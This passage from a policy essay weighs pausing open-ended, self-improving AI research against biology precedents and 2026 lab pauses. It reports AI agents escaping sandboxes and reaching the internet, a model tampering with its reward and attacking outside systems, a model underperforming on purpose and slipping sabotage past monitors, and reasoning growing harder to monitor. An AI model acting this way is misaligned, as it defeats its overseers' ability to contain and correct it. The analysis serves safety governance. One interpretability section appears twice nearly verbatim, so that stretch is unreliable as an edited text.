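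In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*. They argued that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread widely because they would lack natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders not support work towards creating them. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped.

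The boundary is clear for a complete organism but less clear for its parts. Adamala and her colleagues wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue because some could make longer-lasting drugs. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would build mirror proteins, could make those drugs much cheaper, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. Scientists who met in Manchester in September 2025 disagreed about whether to restrict research towards a mirror ribosome.

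The recommendation has no end date, and by late 2026 it was about two years old. UNESCO's bioethics committee has also recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells. Nobody is known to have defied these recommendations, but this is weak evidence that restraint will last. The 2024 paper estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so hardly anyone has had to give up a result within reach.

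Open-endedness research is in nearly the opposite position, because people already run self-rewriting agents and the method is easy to copy. The mirror-life approach of forbidding an end product while allowing work on its parts might still work for AI. For example, a rule could forbid agents that train their own successors without human approval but still allow archives and novelty search. The hard cases would be the AI equivalents of the mirror ribosome, such as a system that writes training environments but doesn't train anything.

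### The laboratories' pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after AI agents in training or testing gained unauthorised access to the internet or to other organisations' computers.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes OpenAI's first pause. The company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

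OpenAI required the strictest isolation for all cyber-related work and for work with Astra, its most capable model at the time. It also required live monitoring for any reinforcement learning or testing with tools if the model was at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads into the new secure environments first, so for a few weeks some safety work went ahead while capability work waited. This was a small-scale version of what the third premise recommends.

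OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before it started the largest run. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after describing it as on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements were in place by then, though the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The same document reports that, in a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the systems around its task in 56 per cent of cases and Astra never did. The result was encouraging, but less than three weeks later OpenAI had to pause again after an incident with a research model.

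The second pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and doing more red teaming. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI's own agents found several more ways out of the research environment, and the company says it fixed them.

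OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using a stored copy of parts of the web. The restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't explained what those safeguards would look like. The restriction replaced a pause that had clear exit conditions. Its own exit condition is vague, but it disrupts OpenAI's work much less because training continues.

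Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments (tasks together with the software that runs and scores them) for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a classifier to detect and block attempts to break out. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments had to wait for human review, and others for a newer version of the classifier.

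*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that neither company came close to a full stop. It treats the pause in training environments as the more important of Anthropic's two measures, and plausibly the much more expensive one.

An earlier freeze at Anthropic may be more instructive for open-ended search. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. For about a month, starting in April, it froze changes to the environments it used in production. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new check before being used again. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could obtain by cheating.

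This was a real case of products being made faster than people could oversee them, which is the main worry about open-ended search. Anthropic paused briefly to increase its capacity for checking, then resumed production. Clune's proposed generator of training environments could make this problem much worse by removing the human effort that limits how many environments a company can produce.

To test what unchecked environments can do, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly. The experiment suggests that the April freeze was worthwhile, though it doesn't measure how much harm the freeze prevented. Anthropic concedes that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings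 as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long.

### Whether the company pauses held

As far as outsiders can tell, both companies kept to their pauses, but most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

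OpenAI says its pauses came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argues that pacing should mean giving a laboratory enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a delay of fixed length. That seems right, but the laboratory then decides how much time is enough, and it has customers and rivals to consider.

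By the end of November 2026 OpenAI was training and releasing models again. It had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, while raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. If so, the pauses did little to hold back the capability that most worries critics of recursive self-improvement.

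OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it is still pacing development and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, a condition it sets out in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

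Carrying out a narrow pause seems easier than committing to a broad one. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), but still stopped some training a few months later.

OpenAI paused mainly to secure its research systems, and Anthropic paused to do the same and to repair its training environments. A determined company can finish this kind of engineering work in weeks. Neither company was waiting for alignment research in general to catch up, and Anthropic resumed most of its training while it was still investigating two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An interpretability breakthrough can't be scheduled like an engineering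 job, so these pauses are weak evidence about whether a company would accept a delay that might last for years.

### Proposals to pace automated AI research

The companies paused alone, and many of their employees doubt that pausing alone can work for long. On 28 July 2026, these employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

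The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated research because no company or country can slow the work by itself, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down but none can risk going first.

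Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field. Within a company, pacing means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Pacing across the field requires companies and governments to coordinate, and outsiders must be able to check that everyone is complying. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a mechanism for this as soon as possible.

Amodei and Pachocki both returned to the subject in September. Pachocki said he hoped for voluntary slowing, and Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could make future pauses much easier to verify, but they wouldn't slow anything by themselves.

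The US government had already shown that it could delay the release of AI models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These limits applied to deployment, and the companies could presumably continue their research.

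President Trump was less receptive to a general slowdown. Axios reported that by mid-September he had rejected AI guardrails, saying that the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks. None of these steps lets anyone set the pace of AI research, though auditors and a working channel to China would help a government that later wanted to do so.

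These proposals concern AI that speeds up AI development, whatever method it uses. A mechanism for pacing such work would probably cover a startup that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on self-improving agents, but it might easily miss an experiment as cheap as the Darwin Gödel Machine. A separate restriction on open-endedness research would add little for the largest projects if governments built this mechanism, and would not affect most of the current acceleration if they didn't.

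The letter also suggests that the narrower proposal might get little support. More than a thousand people at AI companies were worried enough about automated research to sign a public statement, but they agreed only on a request for tools. Fewer people have thought about open-ended search as a separate danger, and stopping it now would be a much bigger demand.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Number of actors | Clarity of boundary | Commercial stakes | Ease of verification |
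|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A fairly small group of laboratories | High, because it named kinds of experiment | Low | Low, but many researchers depended on public funders |
| Mirror bacteria | Few laboratories could attempt one | High for whole cells, disputed for parts | Low so far | Probably fair while the work needs unusual materials |
| Company pauses, 2026 | One company at a time | High inside the company | Very high | Low for outsiders |
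| Pacing automated AI research | The leading laboratories and several governments | Low so far | Very high | Low until someone builds the tools |
| Slowing open-endedness research | Universities, startups and large laboratories | Low | High for some startups, modest elsewhere | Very low for cheap experiments |

Open-endedness research is a worse candidate for a pause than the two biological cases in nearly every respect. Its boundary is harder to define, and it has more money behind it. The main advantage of slowing it, compared with the proposal to pace automated AI research, is that most AI companies could give up archives and novelty search without losing much of what they now sell, though a startup such as Recursive would lose its whole strategy.

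The company pauses happened in one of the most competitive industries in the world, so high commercial stakes don't rule out restraint, but they do seem to shorten it. Biologists, with little money at risk, waited seven months in 1974, while OpenAI's full stop in September lasted 11 days. The comparison is rough because the problems were different, but anyone who wants open-endedness research to wait for years can't point to a company here that paused for that long.

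Who calls for a pause also matters. Berg and Adamala both gave up experiments of their own before asking anyone else to, and their colleagues could hardly dismiss them as outsiders who didn't understand the science. The leading researchers in open-endedness mostly want the work to continue, so a moratorium would probably have to come from outside the field. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed one in July 1976, when it halted higher-risk recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. It let the work go ahead about seven months later, after a panel of residents had studied the question. But the universities couldn't easily leave the city, whereas an open-endedness startup can rent computers in another country.

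## When a delay should end, and the alternatives to one

The biologists at Asilomar could end their moratorium because they had agreed on containment measures to replace it. A critic who wants open-endedness research to wait "until alignment catches up" similarly needs to say what result would show that it had. OpenAI has taken a similar position on recursive self-improvement without naming such a result. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes its view, from September 2026, that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI adds that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices, but neither condition is specific enough to show that a developer has failed to meet it.

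A usable criterion for ending a delay in open-endedness research would need separate tests of interpretability, alignment and monitoring, because a developer could pass one and fail the others.

### Reading a network nobody designed

In 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues called for automatic interpretability, meaning methods for working out how an unfamiliar network operates without much manual analysis. They conceded that interpretability is hard to turn into a machine-learning problem because it is so ill-defined.

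A test could avoid this problem by asking investigators to find faults. One team lets a search design the architectures of 20 agents, then hides a fault in some of them, such as a rule to leak passwords after a certain date. A second team, which has never seen the architectures, gets a week to identify the faulty agents. The search continues, and the teams repeat the exercise with later agents. Interpretability passes if the investigators keep finding the faults without needing more time. The numbers are arbitrary, but the teams do need to repeat the exercise, because a method that takes longer with each generation will eventually fall behind the search.

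One of the most prominent interpretability results of 2026 concerns a network that people did design. In July, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens to look inside Claude for thoughts it could put into words. (A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which show how small changes in a function's inputs change its outputs.) They found a fairly small set of internal patterns that Claude uses for deliberate reasoning. For example, when the pattern for "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still conversed normally but could no longer do its more complex reasoning.

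This should help an overseer, because it suggests where to look for a deliberate plan. But most of what Claude does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve these patterns, so an agent might do harm by habit without them showing any sign of it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places the patterns in a band of the model's intermediate layers. A search that invented its own architectures might produce nothing comparable. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the lens works outside Claude, but applying it to another language model is a much easier test than applying it to a design no person has seen.

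Today's self-rewriting agents are less of a problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, never changes its language model, so what researchers learn about that model holds for the whole run. The stricter test becomes necessary only when a search retrains models or designs new ones. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested applying existing interpretability tools to agents from current open-ended searches to see how well the tools work, which is a sensible first step.

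### Alignment that lasts through self-modification

An agent that behaves well after one change to itself may not behave well after the next. Simple statistics show how much testing would be needed to justify a long run.

Suppose each self-modification has the same small chance $p$ of breaking the agent's alignment, independently of the others. A regulator is willing to accept a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next $N$ changes, which means that

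$$(1-p)^N\ge 0.9.$$

A tester runs $n$ trial changes and sees no failures. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is low enough, the tester needs a clean record so long that it would rarely happen by luck if $p$ were any higher. At the highest acceptable $p$, that means $(1-p)^n\le 0.05$. Putting the two conditions together gives

$$\frac{n}{N}\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9}\approx 28.$$

The tester needs about 28 clean trials for each change the regulator then permits. Permission for 80 changes, the length of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, would take nearly 2,300 trials. At that run's average of about $275 an iteration, the trials would cost a little over $600,000. A well-funded startup could afford that, but most university groups couldn't, and the permission would run out after 80 changes.

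Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that later changes will resemble those already tested, and an open-ended search tends to produce changes that don't. Testing alone can therefore justify only short extensions. A longer one would need some reason to expect alignment to hold, such as a demonstration that the agent can't alter the parts of its code that enforce safety.

Current agents are nowhere near passing, since in most experiments so far they became less safe as they changed.

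### Reading a network nobody designed

In 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues called for automatic interpretability, meaning methods for working out how an unfamiliar network operates without much manual analysis. They conceded that interpretability is too ill-defined to turn easily into a machine-learning problem.

A test could avoid this problem by having investigators look for planted faults. One team lets a search design the architectures of 20 agents, then hides a fault in some of them, such as a rule to leak passwords after a certain date. A second team, which has never seen the architectures, gets a week to identify the faulty agents. The teams repeat the exercise with later agents as the search continues. Interpretability passes if the second team keeps finding the faults without needing more time. The numbers are arbitrary, but the repetition is essential because a method that takes longer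 with each generation will eventually fall behind the search.

One of the most prominent interpretability results of 2026 concerns a network that people did design. In July, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens to search Claude for thoughts that it could put into words. (A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how small changes in a function's inputs alter its outputs.) They found a fairly small set of internal patterns that Claude uses for deliberate reasoning. For example, when the pattern for "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

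Alignment has improved for models that stay fixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But fixed models can still surprise their developers if they run for long enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one whose failures the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. That was a reasonable way to handle one model, but if a system kept changing, its developers might have to write new tests indefinitely.

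### Monitoring at the speed of the search

A monitor passes if it catches planted violations before the faulty agent can produce descendants, and keeps doing so as the search speeds up. OpenAI's monitoring gives some idea of what speed is possible now. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a central control can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

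Responding within an hour or so would have been quick enough for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced a new agent about every four hours on average. A search that produced one every minute would have made about 60 more agents in that time.

The extra 20% of compute for monitoring looks manageable, though The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If the compute needed for monitoring stays proportional to output, a developer can expand both together, but more novel products would probably need checks that use more compute.

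The more serious difficulty is that monitors can now learn less from a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, which they check for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that text. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose undetected, and it sometimes got certain acts of sabotage past the company's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

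Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent for chain-of-thought controllability, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol. Forkast presents the increase as an improvement, but it is bad for monitoring, because a model that can control its visible reasoning can more easily leave something out of it.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and the most worrying results came from tests in which people had told it to evade the monitors. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Still, *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, says that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be inadequate for what developers now use it for.

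Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. The model reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning. Several experts told Fortune (2026) they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning.

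If one design choice by people can weaken a monitoring method, a search through thousands of designs could weaken it more, particularly if the search rewards performance but not legibility. Classifiers that read internal activity have this problem too, because developers would presumably have to rebuild them for each new architecture.

### If nobody ever passes

Astra's results suggest an objection to any exit criterion. Alignment scores improved from Sol to Astra but monitorability fell, so a delay that required progress on both would have moved closer to its end on one measure and further from it on the other. The language models inside open-ended agents would also keep changing during a narrow delay, because ordinary AI research would continue. Researchers might spend three years learning to interpret a 2026 model, only to find that everyone had moved to a different architecture and the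 criterion had been met only for systems nobody wanted to build.

A delay could hold up the research needed to end it. *Position* suggests using open-ended AI to automate interpretability research, and proposes overseers that may be open-ended themselves and evolve alongside the systems they watch. If those turn out to be the best way to pass the tests for ending a delay, a ban on open-ended systems would block them too. Exempting small, isolated experiments would help avoid this.

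One reply to the objection is to set an end date. A delay could lapse after two years unless an independent panel published its reasons for renewing it. Supporters would then have to keep defending the delay with current evidence, although a developer might just wait for the deadline. A fixed length also doesn't guarantee progress on safety. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incidents. Outsiders could confirm that six weeks had passed without being able to check what had improved.

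Another reply is to relax the restriction in stages. Developers could start with isolated agents that edit readable code around a frozen model. These agents need good monitoring but no new interpretability methods. Agents that keep changing after release would also have to pass the alignment test. Searches that retrain models or design new architectures would come last and would need monitoring, the alignment test and new interpretability methods. Some work could then resume before alignment is solved in general, and a failure at one stage wouldn't close the earlier ones.

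OpenAI has proposed something similar for frontier AI as a whole. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a cap on yearly capability growth. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, instead recommends a series of capability thresholds, with developers demonstrating adequate safeguards before they cross each one. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay Jakub Pachocki published eight days earlier. Sam Altman, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, expects the limits to rise as confidence in safety measures grows.

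The proposed yardstick would work badly for self-rewriting agents. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th token that actually appeared, then over $m$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. The Darwin Gödel Machine got better at coding with a frozen language model, so the model's perplexity didn't change. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, InfoCom reports. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside it, and open-ended systems would have to be measured almost entirely by those.

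### Budgets and sandboxes

Several alternatives would let the research continue under conditions. Each answers part of the argument for a delay.

| Alternative | What it answers | What it leaves open | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or complexity budgets | Loss of steerability | Small changes that do great harm | Mostly a proposal |
| Sandboxes | Harm from systems that people can't steer | Capability gains, and behaviour outside the sandbox | Yes, and agents have escaped |
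| Audits | Whether outsiders can check a restriction | Changes made after the audit | Yes, at large laboratories |
| Safety cases before large runs | Whether safeguards arrive first | Cheap experiments | Yes, at OpenAI |
| Faster protective capabilities | Whether safeguards arrive first | Steerability of open-ended systems | In part |

The toy example of an overseer falling behind supported a limit on output, and *Position* proposes two ways to apply one. A budget could cap how much each artifact differs from the last, or the search could stay within a fixed distance of behaviour that people already know is safe. With a budget of $\epsilon$ per step, a search can end up $n\epsilon$ from its starting point after $n$ steps, and nothing limits $n$. If every artifact has to stay within $\epsilon$ of a fixed set of safe behaviours, the search can't drift, but it will probably run out of new things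 to find and stop being open-ended. A workable compromise would be to add artifacts to the safe set only after people had studied them, so that the search advanced only as fast as people could review its output.

Either way, the designer has to assume that bigger changes are more dangerous, but the experiments on self-modifying agents give little support for that. AFlow made an agent much more likely to write malware by adding extra attempts and a step that chose among them. A budget that counted lines of code might well have allowed that change. *Position* suggests that language models could judge novelty and risk in complicated cases, but only as a direction for research.

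Sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do while people learn to oversee it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now runs models inside virtual machines on clusters cut off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. It relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment after release. That order makes sense for a model that stops changing when training ends, but a self-evolving agent would keep changing after release, when developers rely most on alignment they had checked earlier.

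Agents that behave well in a sandbox may also behave badly outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from agents that worked in simulation and failed in the real world. They suggested using two simulations, a crude one for training and a more accurate one as a stand-in for reality. A developer could do the same with coding agents by evolving them in one sandbox and testing them in another with different tools and permissions.

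### Audits and safety cases

*Position* recommends that policymakers require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. An audit could make a restriction believable to rivals and the public, which a company's own assurances can't do. But one inspection isn't enough for a self-modifying agent, because an auditor who inspects it in March knows little about the agent that exists in June. Auditors would also need complete records, because open-ended runs are hard to reproduce. OpenAI's training guidelines from September 2026 recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once accounts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive already preserves much of an agent's ancestry, which would make an auditor's job easier.

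The same guidelines call for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment. Altman, quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, said OpenAI now writes safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to meaningfully improve a model's capabilities.

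卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. The training team makes the case that its alignment methods, containment and monitoring are good enough for the run. Someone outside the team looks for flaws in that case and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company should be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

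This comes closer than the other alternatives to requiring safeguards before capability. It also suits a changing system better than a one-time certificate, because permission can be withdrawn when new evidence appears. However, everyone with a veto works for the company and has reasons to want the run to go ahead. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

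The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. The Darwin Gödel Machine involves no training, so they wouldn't require a safety case for it. Guidelines for open-ended systems would have to apply to any kind of self-modification and state how many changes a safety case covers before a new one is needed.

### Speeding up protection

People could also leave open-endedness research alone and try to develop safeguards sooner. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, an unfinished note from the research organisation Forethought, combines this approach with a narrow restriction. An international project would have a monopoly on very large training runs that aim to automate AI research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis,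 ethical deliberation, negotiating agreements and education.

Companies would probably resist this less than a broad ban, because they could still do most frontier work and sell it. Other countries would have less reason to race if they could use many of the results. Some capabilities, such as finding agreements that benefit both sides, are useful even when a rival has them. The note concedes that it may be hard to cover every dangerous capability, or to stop someone from fine-tuning a permitted model into a forbidden one.

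The restriction has a large gap for open-ended systems, because the threshold would apply only to huge training runs and an agent that rewrites itself may need no training. The list of protective capabilities also consists mostly of ways to help people make decisions. With better forecasting, a government might learn that self-improving agents were about to become dangerous, but nobody would learn how to steer them. Funding interpretability and monitoring would address that more directly, and Anthropic's automated alignment researchers show that AI can already do some of this work.

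Governments can take these measures and still prepare for a delay. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want the United States to act now so that it could slow automated AI research later if necessary. They favor steps it would have little reason to regret if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. They also warn against slowing AI lightly, because AI could bring new cures and other large benefits. A funder could apply the same approach to open-endedness research by paying for the fault-finding and self-modification tests this year, while agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine are still cheap to run and easy to read.
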